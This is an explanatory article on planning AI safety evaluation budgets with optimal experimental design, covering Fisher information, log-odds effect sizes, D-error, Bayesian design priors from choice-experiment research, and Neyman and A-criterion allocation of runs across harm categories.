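# Allocating AI Evaluation Budgets with Prior Information about Effect Sizes

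## What is being allocated, and why the best allocation depends on unknown results

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of questions, prompts or tasks, scores the answers, and reports a summary such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Every attempt takes money and time, so the evaluator can make only a limited number and has to decide how to allocate them before seeing any answers. Statisticians have studied such decisions for about a century, under the name of optimal experimental design. Researchers who run choice experiments (surveys in which people pick between described options, such as two train journeys with different fares) have worked out how these decisions can be improved by rough advance knowledge of effect sizes, meaning how much the things under comparison differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that the literature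 on AI evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments.

### Items, runs and the budget

An *item* is one test question, prompt or task. A *run* is one attempt by one model at one item. The budget is the number of runs the evaluator can pay for. If every model attempts every item equally often, the budget equals items times repeats times models. In many safety evaluations, a run has a yes/no outcome, which is whether the model produced the unwanted behaviour. The *violation rate* is the probability that the model produces that behaviour in a run.

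The number of model calls grows quickly because tasks, items and repeats multiply. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a suite of 200 tasks (here, groups of related questions) with 1,000 items each and 5 repeats per item, which takes one million calls for a single model. An evaluator with one million calls in total and four models to compare has to cut something. Keeping 250 items per task would fit the budget, as would keeping 50 of the 200 tasks. Running each item only once would also fit, with 200,000 calls left over. Each of these cuts loses different information.

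A call that answers one multiple-choice question is cheap, and even a million of them may be affordable. Agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser, can cost far more. Pilditch notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. Typical costs are lower but still add up. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) examined the cost records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents on several benchmarks. One pass over 50 items of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair problems, cost a median of $163, and the average cost per item ranged from 8 cents to $32 depending on the model and the software around it. The most expensive pass over GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, cost $2,829.

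All 242 passes on the leaderboard cost about $46,000, mostly for one run per item. Five runs per item would have cost around $230,000 at the same prices. Costs also multiply for developers who test a model repeatedly while building it. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified with a frontier model at several hundred dollars and notes that a development cycle may need dozens of passes. These are capability benchmarks, but a safety test that runs an agent through a long task requires the same kind of computation.

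Counting the budget in runs is a simplification, since runs differ in cost. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared several ways of choosing a fifth of the items in SWE-bench Verified. The full set cost about $225, so a fifth would cost about $45 if every item cost the same, but the selections cost between $41 and $80. Two plans with the same number of runs can therefore differ almost twofold in cost. Runs are still the natural unit for explaining how allocation works, and differences in cost can be added afterwards.

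### Why a score is uncertain

Suppose a model complies with 12 of 100 harmful requests. A second evaluation of the same model would probably produce a different count, for two separate reasons.

One reason a measured refusal rate is uncertain is the choice of items. The 100 requests stand in for a much larger number of possible requests, and another 100 would have been somewhat easier or harder to refuse. Miller therefore treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a larger unseen population. The other reason is that a model's answers to a single item vary, since language models normally choose their words with some randomness. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every prompt its own probability of producing the behaviour in question. A single run shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time,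 so a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards one time in five will look safe in most single-run evaluations.

Tests that look alike can differ a good deal in how much of their variation is between questions and how much is within one question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statistical model to separate the two. The institute's summary, NIST's *New Report*, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems that ask whether a logical argument is valid, their performance varied less between questions and more within each one.

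Extra repeats reduce the uncertainty from a model varying its answers to the same item, but reducing the uncertainty from an unlucky draw of items takes more items. How much each source matters also depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on exactly the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The draw of items adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy. A safety evaluator usually cares about requests that nobody has written yet, so both sources matter.

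### Rates, log-odds and effect sizes

An *effect size* is how far a model, an item type or a condition shifts the outcome. It can be stated simply as a difference in rates. If wrapping a harmful request in a fictional story raises the violation rate from 1% to 2%, the effect is one percentage point. Differences in rates are easy to read but awkward to use in statistical models. For example, an effect of minus three points is impossible for an item type that starts at 1%, because a rate can't fall below zero.

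Statistical models of yes/no outcomes usually work with log-odds instead of rates. If the violation rate is p, the odds of a violation are p/(1−p), so a rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The *log-odds* is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a rate of 50%, about −4.60 at 1% and about +4.60 at 99%. It has no upper or lower limit, so a model can add effects to it without producing a rate below 0% or above 100%. An increase of one percentage point is an effect of about 0.70 in log-odds when the rate goes from 1% to 2%, but only 0.04 when it goes from 50% to 51%. Adding 0.70 to the log-odds at 50% raises the rate to 67%.

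Evaluators don't know the effect sizes before an evaluation, but they often know something about them. A *prior distribution* expresses this partial knowledge in numbers by assigning a plausibility to each possible value of an unknown quantity. An evaluator who has seen fictional framing work on earlier models might describe its effect with a bell curve centred on 0.70, with 95% of its weight between 0 and 1.4. For an item type with a violation rate of 1% without the framing, this means the evaluator expects a rate between 1% and 4% with it, most likely near 2%.

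### How much one run tells

Some runs are more informative than others. If an evaluator already knows that a model refuses a certain request nearly every time, seeing it refuse again teaches them almost nothing. *Fisher information* quantifies this difference, and for a yes/no outcome it can be derived in a few lines.

Let y be 1 if a run produces the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not, and write η for the log-odds of the violation rate p. The logarithm of the probability of observing y is

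y·log p + (1−y)·log(1−p) = y·η − log(1 + e^η).

Now ask how fast this expression changes as η changes. Its slope with respect to η is y − p. If the slope tends to be far from zero, neighbouring values of η assign noticeably different probabilities to the same result, and the run helps to tell them apart. The slope is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and at the true η it averages out to zero, so the useful measure is the average of its square. With probability p the run is a violation and the slope is 1−p; with probability 1−p it is not, and the slope is −p. The average of the square is

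p·(1−p)² + (1−p)·p² = p(1−p).

This is the information one run provides about the log-odds. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the same expression for the weight of each observation in a logistic model, the standard model for yes/no data.

The information is highest at a violation rate of 50%, where it is 0.25. At 1% it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. Ndzomga notes that it falls to half its maximum at rates of roughly 15% and 85%, so it stays fairly high across a wide middle range and drops steeply only towards 0% and 100%.

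Information adds up over independent runs, and the standard error of the estimated log-odds (its typical distance from the truth) is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With 400 runs on an item type that has a 50% violation rate, the total information is 100 and the standard error is 0.1. With 400 runs at a 1% rate, the total is about 4 and the standard error is 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 at that rate would take about 10,000 runs.

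All this depends on measuring in log-odds. If the evaluator instead wants the rate to within a fixed number of percentage points, the reverse is true, because an estimated rate varies most near 50%. The 400 runs above pin down the 1% rate to about half a point and the 50% rate to about two and a half. In Pilditch's tests of a program that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough, scores in the middle of the range likewise needed more runs than scores near the top or bottom. But when the rate is 1%, an error of half a point leaves open whether violations happen once in 200 runs or once in 70. Evaluators want to know about such differences when the behaviour is rare and harmful, and the log-odds scale reflects them.

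### The circular problem

The information in a run depends on p, which the evaluation is supposed to estimate. The best plan therefore depends on results that aren't yet known.

Suppose a team has 1,200 runs to estimate how much one model's log-odds of a violation differ between plain harmful requests and the same requests inside a fictional story. For simplicity, all items of one type have the same violation rate. If the two rates are equal, the best plan is 600 runs each. If the rates are 1% for plain requests and 50% for stories, each plain run gives much less information about the log-odds, and the best split is about 1,000 plain runs to 200 story runs. An even split would then make the variance of the estimated difference (the square of its standard error) about 45% larger than necessary. If the team guessed the rates the wrong way round and gave the plain requests only 200 runs, the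 variance would be about four times as large as necessary. The team would also see only about two violations among the plain requests, too few for the large-sample formulas behind these figures to be more than a rough guide.

This difficulty is older than AI evaluation. Cochran (1972), in *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, traces it to a problem Fisher solved in 1922: estimating the density of tiny organisms in a liquid when the laboratory can tell only whether a sample contains any. Fisher found that the best plan is to dilute the liquid until about 20% of samples contain none. Choosing that dilution requires knowing the density, which experimenters in this field may know only to within a factor of 100 or 1,000. Cochran points out that the statistician can promise the best design only if the experimenter supplies the density, and an experimenter who could do that would not need the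 statistician.

*Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) calls this the design dependence problem and judges that 25 years of work had produced only partial solutions. In one of Atkinson and Woods's examples, the log-odds rise linearly with a setting the experimenter controls, as they might with insecticide dose, and the experimenter picks the settings that would be best if the slope were 0.5. If the slope is really 2, nearly every response at those settings is predictable in advance, and the experiment is only 5.72% as efficient as the best design. It would need about 17 times as many trials to reach the same precision. Better advance knowledge reduces the loss. For logistic models, *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) found only small losses from planning around a single guess when the plausible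 values lay close to it.

Deciding how many runs to buy in total faces the same obstacle. Power analysis, the usual tool, calculates the sample needed to detect an effect of a given size, but Pilditch objects that it requires effect size estimates that evaluators of language models may not have. Past results sometimes provide the missing information. Ndzomga's method for cheaper agent rankings keeps only the items that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, where p(1−p) is close to its peak. The method relies on earlier agents having attempted every item, and a new safety test has no such record.

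A planner who has to commit before the results exist can do one of three things:

- assume that no item type or model differs from another, which gives a *zero-effect design*;
- settle on one assumed set of values and plan as if it were true, which gives a *point-guess design*;
- spread the bet over a prior distribution and choose the plan that does best on average, which gives a *Bayesian design*.

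An evaluator who can look at results during the evaluation may also start from any of these and revise the plan along the way.

The prior used for planning is distinct from any prior used to calculate the reported result. The planner uses the *design prior*, a distribution of plausible values, only to choose an allocation. The *analysis prior*, if there is one, is combined with the data to produce the published estimate. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) credits the distinction to work on clinical trials by O'Hagan and Stevens in 2001. A drug company may know a lot about its product, but regulators are unlikely to let the company's beliefs influence the decision. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (2019) accordingly pairs a design prior that represents everything the researchers believe with an analysis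 prior that contains almost no information. An AI developer testing its own model is in much the same position as the drug company. It can reasonably use its belief that violations are rare to allocate runs, while calculating the published violation rate from the results of those runs alone.

Some methods use the same distribution to allocate runs and to estimate results. Kher and colleagues start with a prior on each prompt's probability, update it after every run, and use the updated distribution both to select the next prompt and to report the result. This requires only one distribution, but anyone who doubts the prior then has reason to doubt the reported result as well as the choice of prompts.

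## Designing for no effect, for one guess, or for a range of values

Planning a choice experiment is much like planning a safety evaluation, with respondents in place of models and survey questions in place of items. Marketing researchers took up the problem in the 1990s and have since compared zero-effect, point-guess and Bayesian designs in some detail.

### From choices to information

Researchers call each question in a choice experiment a *choice set*. It offers two or more options and describes each by a few attributes, such as the duration and fare of a train journey. The usual model of the answers is the *multinomial logit model*. It assigns every option a utility, which is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random term for everything the attributes leave out. The weights, written β, are the unknown coefficients that the experiment has to estimate. If x_j is the list of option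 j's attributes, the probability that a respondent chooses option j is

p_j = exp(x_j·β) / Σ_r exp(x_r·β),

where the sum runs over all the options in the choice set. With two options, the log-odds of choosing the first are (x_1 − x_2)·β. The coefficients are therefore effect sizes in log-odds, and the model is the same logistic model that describes a run with a yes/no outcome.

An experiment with several coefficients needs a table of information, the *information matrix*, instead of a single number. For one choice set it is

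I(β) = Σ_j p_j (x_j − m)(x_j − m)ᵀ, with m = Σ_j p_j x_j.

Here m is the average of the options' attributes, weighted by how often people choose each option, and the matrix records how widely the options scatter around it. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that a correct measure of a design's efficiency has to centre and weight the attributes by the choice probabilities. With two options the formula shrinks to

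I(β) = p(1−p) · d dᵀ, with d = x_1 − x_2.

The factor p(1−p) is the information in a single yes/no run, and d lists the attributes on which the two options differ. A choice set provides almost no information if nearly everyone picks the same option, because p(1−p) is then close to zero. It also provides none about any attribute on which the two options agree. The information in a whole design is the sum of the matrices of all its choice sets, multiplied by the number of respondents.

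These formulas don't include the actual answers. Bliemer and Rose (2021), in the handbook chapter *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, point out that this makes planning possible, because a researcher can calculate the information from the attributes and a guess at the choice probabilities before anyone has responded.

### The D-error

To rank designs, the researcher has to reduce the information matrix to one number. The most common choice is the *D-error*,

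D(β) = det(I(β))^(−1/K),

where K is the number of coefficients and det is the determinant, which measures the volume of the matrix. A lower D-error is better. With a single coefficient, the D-error is one over the information, which is the variance of the estimate. The exponent −1/K puts the measure on a convenient scale: doubling the number of respondents halves the D-error. A design with a D-error 20% lower than another's therefore needs 20% fewer respondents for the same precision.

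Suppose a survey asks each respondent two questions about train journeys, which are either fast or slow and either cheap or expensive. In a *crossed* design, the first question is a choice between a fast, cheap train and a slow, expensive one, and the second is between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one. A *same-fare* design keeps the second question but replaces the first with a choice between a fast and a slow train at the same fare.

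If neither speed nor fare matters to anyone, respondents choose each train with probability 0.5, so p(1−p) is 0.25 for every question. The D-error per respondent is then 2 for the crossed design and 4 for the same-fare design, so the crossed design needs half as many respondents. If being fast and being cheap each add 2 to the log-odds, about 98% of respondents will pick the fast, cheap train over the slow, expensive one, and p(1−p) for that question falls to 0.018. The D-errors become 7.52 for the crossed design and 6.17 for the same-fare design, so the same-fare design now needs 18% fewer respondents.

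A design needs more than questions with evenly split answers. In the second scenario, the trade-off between fast and cheap splits respondents exactly in half, which maximizes p(1−p). But a researcher who asked only that question would learn whether people value speed more than a low fare, not how much they value either, so the determinant would be zero and the D-error infinite.

### Why researchers assumed zero effects

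According to Huber and Zwerina, researchers had traditionally built choice designs on the assumption that all coefficients were zero, which meant they didn't have to defend a guess. With β = 0, each of J options has a probability of 1/J, so the unknown coefficients drop out of the information matrix and the best design depends only on the attributes. Bliemer and Rose add that researchers could take a ready-made *orthogonal array*, a table in which every pair of attribute levels occurs equally often, from a book or an online library. For some kinds of experiment, they could also calculate the lowest possible D-error by hand and report their design's efficiency as a percentage of the best.

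Part of the appeal came from linear regression, where an orthogonal design gives uncorrelated estimates whatever the true coefficients are. In choice models this holds only if the answers also split evenly, and Bliemer and Rose note that a design can't be both orthogonal and evenly split unless all the coefficients are zero. In the crossed train design, the estimates for speed and fare are uncorrelated when both effects are zero, but their correlation is 0.87 when both effects are 2, because nearly all the information then comes from a question that sets one attribute against the other.

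Bliemer and Rose construct a design for a choice between two laptops that is 100% efficient under the zero-effect assumption. In two of its choice sets, one laptop is better on processor, storage and price. Almost everyone would choose that laptop, so these choice sets would provide almost no information. The efficiency calculation doesn't reflect this because the zero-effect assumption makes every laptop equally attractive.

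Researchers seldom pay for an experiment on attributes they expect to make no difference, so zero is rarely their best guess. It is still a reasonable fallback for a planner who doesn't know even the direction of an effect, and Bliemer and Rose recommend values at or near zero to anyone unsure of their priors. JMP's *Bayesian D-Optimality* (2025), a help page for a widely used statistics package, lists "utility-neutral" designs, which assume no effect, alongside designs for a single guess and designs for a whole prior.

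### Planning around one guess

Huber and Zwerina replaced the zeros with plausible non-zero values. Their designs have *utility balance*, meaning that the options in each choice set are about equally attractive, so the answers split more evenly. They weighed utility balance against three older principles: orthogonality, using every attribute level equally often, and avoiding options that share a level. The D-error determines how much of one principle to give up for another, as it did for the two train designs.

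Finding the best design requires a search, and the number of candidates is enormous even for small experiments. In Bliemer and Rose's laptop example, each laptop has three attributes with three levels each, which makes 27 possible laptops and 729 possible pairs. There are about 147 quadrillion ways to choose six of these pairs in order, and still about 200 trillion if the order doesn't matter. Researchers therefore start from a reasonable design and improve it by small changes. Huber and Zwerina used two kinds:

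- *Relabelling* exchanges the names of an attribute's levels throughout the design. If "cheap" and "expensive" change places everywhere, a question that set a fast, cheap train against a slow, expensive one becomes a real trade-off, and so does every other question of that form.
- *Swapping* exchanges the levels of an attribute between the options of a single choice set, so the researcher can repair one lopsided question without touching the rest.

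Across five experimental designs, Huber and Zwerina found that utility balance cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. Zwerina (1997), in *Using Priors in Choice Designs*, describes designs of this kind as 10–50% more efficient than designs that falsely assume zero effects. These claims aren't quite equivalent, since a design that is 50% more efficient needs only a third fewer respondents, but either gain is large enough to matter in a budget.

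The figures depend on a reasonable guess. Zwerina notes that such designs are more efficient near the assumed values, and Huber and Zwerina's gains shrank but did not disappear when they deliberately used badly wrong guesses.

### Averaging over a prior

A planner with a single guess has to act as if it were certain. In *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs* (2001), Zsolt Sándor and Michel Wedel proposed choosing the design with the lowest *average* D-error over a prior distribution π(β), which they obtained from managers. (Marketing researchers often call choice experiments "conjoint" experiments.) The quantity to minimise is

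D_B = ∫ D(β) π(β) dβ.

In the train example, a planner might think it equally likely that both effects are 0 or that both are 2. The average D-error is then (2 + 7.52)/2 = 4.76 for the crossed design and (4 + 6.17)/2 = 5.09 for the same-fare design. The planner should choose the crossed design because its average is lower, even though it is worse when both effects are 2.

With many coefficients and a continuous prior, nobody can solve the integral exactly, so the planner approximates it by simulation. Sándor and Wedel (2003), in *Differentiated Bayesian Conjoint Choice Designs*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

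1. Draw many sets of coefficients from the prior. The 2001 paper used 1,000.
2. Start from a design that uses all levels equally often and repeats as few as possible within a choice set.
3. Change the design slightly, calculate its D-error for every set of coefficients, and take the average. Keep the change if the average has fallen.
4. Repeat until no further change helps.

Sándor and Wedel added *cycling* to relabelling and swapping. Cycling rotates the levels of an attribute (cheap becomes medium, medium becomes expensive, expensive becomes cheap) and combines the rotation with swaps. When an attribute has three or more levels, cycling can produce designs that swapping alone can't.

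Most researchers now use a different search, *coordinate exchange*. It goes through the design one attribute of one option at a time, tries every level, and keeps the best. Because it accepts only improvements, it can get stuck at a design that no single change improves but that is not the best, so researchers run it from many random starting points. Mao, Kessels and van der Zanden (2024), in *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing*, tested simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design, often at first and less often as the search goes on, so that it can escape designs where coordinate exchange would get stuck. Given the same computing time, simulated annealing found better designs under all five priors they tried, but the difference was small. Coordinate exchange reached on average 96.4% of simulated annealing's efficiency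 when the prior was wide and preferences were strong, and 99.5% when the prior was narrow and preferences were weak. A planner stands to lose a few per cent by using coordinate exchange, much less than the 10–50% at stake in Huber and Zwerina's comparison.

Sándor and Wedel minimise the average D-error, whereas Mao and colleagues and JMP maximise the average logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix. The two criteria always rank designs in the same order for a single set of coefficients. They can disagree when averaged over a range of coefficients, because the average D-error gives much more weight to cases in which the experiment would yield very little information.

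### What admitting uncertainty gained

In 2001, Sándor and Wedel compared Bayesian designs with the standard designs of the time, which assumed fixed, plausible values for the coefficients. They wrote in a later paper that the Bayesian designs were substantially more efficient over a wide range of true coefficients and did better even when the prior was fairly uninformative.

Sándor and Wedel's gain came from allowing for error in the guess. It is separate from the gain Huber and Zwerina measured, which came from replacing zeros with a sensible guess.

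The point-guess design performs best when the true coefficients are at or very near the guess, because a successful search finds the design with the lowest D-error at that point. The Bayesian design gives up some precision there to lose less at other values. When the prior is very narrow, the two searches end at nearly the same design, and the 2001 study found little difference in efficiency when the true coefficients were close to the assumed ones. Sándor and Wedel call this intuitive, because a researcher who already knows the coefficients has little reason to run the experiment.

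Sándor and Wedel's 2003 paper went further by dividing respondents among 2 to 15 versions of the questionnaire, whereas a conventional experiment gives everyone the same choice sets. Nobody had to answer more questions than before. A single questionnaire is the special case in which all the versions are identical, so the best group of versions can never be worse than the best single one. To compare each group with a single Bayesian questionnaire, they drew true coefficients at increasing distances from the assumed ones, with 16,000 draws for each of 168 combinations of experiment size, prior width (the prior's standard deviation) and number of versions.

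For experiments with three attributes of three levels and a prior of width 0.2, the improvement was 5–15% when the true coefficients were close to the assumed ones and 35–55% when they were far away. In the largest experiments, with five attributes of four levels, it ranged from 10% to over 90%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first five or six versions. Building that many took only 25–30% of the computing time of a single Bayesian design, because each version needed far fewer random draws. Together, the versions cover a wider range of questions, so some are informative whatever the true coefficients are.

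The 2003 comparisons were calculated from the D-error formula without any real respondents, and the simulations assume that people choose as the multinomial logit model describes. The simulations also scattered the true coefficients around the planner's guess, so they cover guesses that are off by chance in either direction. The results may differ for a planner whose guesses all err in the same direction.

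### The same decision with test items

A simpler version of this model is enough for test items. Suppose an AI model has an unknown ability θ, each item has a known difficulty b, and the log-odds that the AI model solves the item are θ − b. An AI model of ability 2 then solves an item of difficulty 2 half the time and an item of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time. In a safety test, θ could stand for how readily the AI model produces the unwanted behaviour and b for how strongly the prompt discourages it. One run provides information p(1−p) about θ, where p is the probability that the AI model solves the item or, in a safety test, produces the behaviour. Because θ is the only coefficient, the D-error per run is one over the average information.

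An evaluator can fill the test with items of difficulty 0, with items of difficulty 2, or with equal numbers of items of difficulty 1 and 3. If the model's true ability is 2, the average information per run is:

- 0.105 with every item at difficulty 0
- 0.25 with every item at difficulty 2
- 0.197 with half the items at difficulty 1 and half at difficulty 3

The zero-effect design sets every item's difficulty at 0, which would be best for a model of ability 0. The point-guess design, for an evaluator who correctly guessed an ability of 2, sets every item's difficulty at 2. The zero-effect design needs 2.4 times as many runs to reach the same precision. With 100 runs, the standard error of the estimated ability would be 0.31 for the zero-effect design, 0.20 for the point-guess design and 0.23 for the split test.

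The ranking changes if the evaluator guesses 2 but the true ability is 0 or 4. The table gives the information per run in each case. The last column gives the average D-error per run for an evaluator who considers the three abilities equally likely.

| Difficulty of the items | Ability 0 | Ability 2 | Ability 4 | Average D-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 23.4 |
| All at 2 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 7.68 |
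| Half at 1, half at 3 | 0.121 | 0.197 | 0.121 | 7.21 |

The split test gives 21% less information than the point-guess design if the guess is right and 15% more if the true ability is 0 or 4. Its average D-error is 6% lower, so it is slightly better on average. The zero-effect design does best if the ability is 0 but is nearly useless if the ability is 4, because the model then solves 98% of the items.

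Spreading the items more widely doesn't always help. With three possible abilities, putting a third of the items at each of 0, 2 and 4 gives an average D-error of 7.54, which is better than putting every item at 2 but worse than splitting them between 1 and 3. Items at 0 or 4 are highly informative for one of the three abilities and almost uninformative for another, whereas items at 1 and 3 are moderately informative for two. Moving the two difficulties from 1 and 3 to 0.8 and 3.2 lowers the average only to 7.17, so the evaluator doesn't need to place the items exactly.

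Which test is better also depends on the criterion. If the evaluator averages the information, the test with every item at 2 is better, at 0.153 per run against 0.146 for the split test. If the evaluator averages the logarithm, as Mao and colleagues do, the split test is better by 1.4%, and if the evaluator averages the D-error, it is better by 6%. An evaluator who most wants to avoid an inconclusive evaluation has reason to prefer the D-error.

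The better design depends on how sure the evaluator is of the guess. The point-guess design has a lower average D-error than the split test only if the evaluator gives ability 2 a probability above about 54%, with the remainder divided equally between 0 and 4.

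## Choosing what the budget should estimate

Marketing researchers usually want every coefficient in a choice experiment, so the D-error, which combines the precision of all of them, suits their purpose. A safety evaluator may instead want one overall violation rate, a separate rate for each kind of request, or an answer to whether a model stays under a limit. The evaluator has to choose among these before a prior can help, because the prior only supplies plausible violation rates, which the evaluator uses to calculate how precisely each allocation would estimate the chosen quantity. With the same prior, the best allocation can put most of the runs where violations are common or where they are rare, depending on that quantity.

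### Three goals for the same 3,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 runs to test one model on three categories of harmful request: insults, phishing emails and instructions for making weapons. Based on earlier models, the evaluator expects violation rates of 30%, 5% and 0.5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all items in a category have the same rate and that knowing one category's rate doesn't help predict another's.

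If category i receives n_i runs, the variance of its estimated rate is p_i(1−p_i)/n_i, and the variance of its estimated log-odds is roughly 1/(n_i·p_i(1−p_i)). Several goals then come down to minimising a sum of the form

Σ a_i/n_i, with Σ n_i = 3,000,

where the goal and the expected rates fix the numbers a_i. One more run in category i lowers the sum by about a_i/n_i². If an extra run helped more in one category than in another, the evaluator could improve the plan by moving a run there, so at the best allocation the gain is the same everywhere. This means that n_i is proportional to √a_i. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, derive the exact version for whole numbers of runs: the gain from one more run is a_i/(n_i(n_i+1)), and an evaluator who hands out the runs one at a time, always where this gain is largest, ends at the best possible allocation.

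For the equally weighted average of the three rates, a_i is proportional to p_i(1−p_i). The square roots of p_i(1−p_i) are 0.458, 0.218 and 0.071, so insults get 1,841 runs, phishing 876 and weapons 283. The variance of the average is 29% lower than with 1,000 runs per category. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman on survey sampling. *Position* (2025) proposes it for dividing model queries among the questions of a benchmark.

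An evaluator who cares about each category separately might minimise the sum of the three log-odds variances. Then a_i is 1/(p_i(1−p_i)), and the order of the allocations reverses. Insults get 313 runs, phishing 657 and weapons 2,030, and the summed variance is about 35% lower than with equal shares. This is called the A-criterion, and *Optimal Weights for Experimental Designs on Linearly Independent Support Points* (1991) gives an explicit formula for the best weights in linear models where, as here, each cell could have its own parameter.

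The D-criterion, which minimises the D-error, gives 1,000 runs to each category whatever the expected rates are. The table compares the three allocations on the two quantities an evaluator might want.

| Allocation | Insults | Phishing | Weapons | Standard error of the average rate | Summed variance of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the average rate | 1,841 | 876 | 283 | 0.45 points | 0.737 |
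| Best for the separate log-odds | 313 | 657 | 2,030 | 0.91 points | 0.146 |
| Best by the D-criterion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.54 points | 0.227 |

Choosing the wrong goal increases variance much more here than ignoring the prior would. Allocating for the average rate makes the summed log-odds variance five times its minimum, and allocating for the log-odds makes the variance of the average rate four times its minimum. Equal shares are never best for either quantity, but their variance is never far above the minimum.

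The allocation also depends on how the average weights the categories. If insults, phishing and weapons made up 10%, 30% and 60% of the harmful requests the model receives, an evaluator who wanted the overall violation rate would multiply each category's square root by its share, and the allocation would become 895, 1,278 and 827. Morikawa and colleagues also divide by the square root of the cost per run, so if one category's runs cost four times as much, its number of runs relative to the other categories is halved.

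The 29% saving depends on the categories having very different rates. Categories with rates of 30% and 50% have almost the same standard deviation, and Neyman allocation between them would cut the variance by only 0.2%. Gains on real test sets have been smaller than 29%. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty to group a knowledge benchmark's questions and approximate each group's variability. The mean squared error of its allocation averaged about 84% of that from uniform sampling, close to the result with the true variances. On a dataset of online comments, Morikawa and colleagues improved on equal allocation by 7–14%.

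### Why the gains from choice experiments don't carry over

The equal shares under the D-criterion follow from the information matrix. A run on phishing tells the evaluator nothing about insults or weapons, so the matrix has the information for each category on its diagonal, n_i·p_i(1−p_i), and zeros elsewhere. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of the diagonal:

det I = (n_1·n_2·n_3) × (p_1(1−p_1)·p_2(1−p_2)·p_3(1−p_3)).

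The evaluator controls only the first bracket, and the unknown rates appear only in the second. Three numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the best allocation is 1,000 each. Averaging over a prior changes only the second bracket, whether the planner averages the D-error or the logarithm of the determinant, so the best allocation stays the same.

This is a general property of designs with as many cells as parameters. *D-optimal Designs with Ordered Categorical Data* (2015) states it for yes/no outcomes with assumed parameter values, and *Bayesian D-optimal designs for error-in-variables models* (2016) proves the corresponding result for a different class of models with a prior on the parameters.

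In the choice experiments, every question gave information about the same few coefficients, so a better question could replace a lopsided one. The evaluator in the example has three fixed categories, each with its own rate, so no number of well-chosen phishing runs can replace a weapons run. A prior therefore saves nothing under the D-criterion. The savings of 29% and 35% came from adopting other criteria.

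Under the D-criterion, a prior becomes useful again when cells share parameters. Suppose the evaluator tests phishing and weapons requests, each either plain or wrapped in a fictional story, and assumes that topic and wrapping have separate effects that add up in log-odds. The four cells then share three parameters, a baseline and two effects. *Analytic Solutions for D-optimal Factorial Designs under Generalized Linear Models* (2013) gives the determinant for this case, and the best plan now depends on the expected rates. If neither topic nor wrapping matters, the best plan is 750 runs per cell. If phishing in a story has a rate of 30%, and switching to weapons or removing the story each lowers the log-odds by 2, the four rates are 30%, 5.5%, 5.5% and 0.8%. The best plan then gives 1,000 runs to each of the three cells with higher rates and none to plain weapons requests. Splitting the runs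 equally would take 21% more runs to reach the same D-error.

That saving depends on the assumption that the effects are additive. The evaluator would infer the rate for plain weapons requests without testing any, and only those omitted runs could show that the inference is wrong. If a fourth parameter is added to allow for non-additive effects, there are again as many parameters as cells, and the D-criterion again assigns 750 runs to each cell.

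The width of the prior can also matter when cells share parameters. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* studied a logistic model with a baseline and one effect, where the experimenter can set a single factor anywhere between 0 and 1. The best design used two equally weighted settings under narrow priors, and three settings with weights of about 46%, 27% and 27% under wide priors. Under the wide priors, the design based on a point guess retained 93–94% efficiency.

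### Replacing the guesses with priors

So far the three rates have been point guesses. A Bayesian version describes the log-odds η of each category by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For the separate log-odds, the planner needs the average of 1/(p(1−p)) over that curve. Written in log-odds,

1/(p(1−p)) = 2 + e^η + e^(−η).

The average of e^η over a bell curve is e^(μ+σ²/2), and the average of e^(−η) is e^(−μ+σ²/2). Adding the three terms gives

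2 + 2·exp(σ²/2)·cosh(μ),

where cosh(μ) is (e^μ + e^(−μ))/2. The best number of runs in each category is proportional to the square root of this expression. When σ is 0 it reduces to the point-guess formula.

Suppose the evaluator centres the curves on the earlier guesses, so that μ is −0.85 for insults, −2.94 for phishing and −5.29 for weapons, but is less sure about the rarer behaviours and sets σ to 0.5, 1 and 2 in the same order. The 95% ranges for the rates are then about 14–53%, 0.7–27% and 0.01–20%, and the allocation becomes about 146, 374 and 2,480.

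| Goal | Point guesses | Normal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1,841 / 876 / 283 | 1,602 / 888 / 510 |
| Separate log-odds | 313 / 657 / 2,030 | 146 / 374 / 2,480 |
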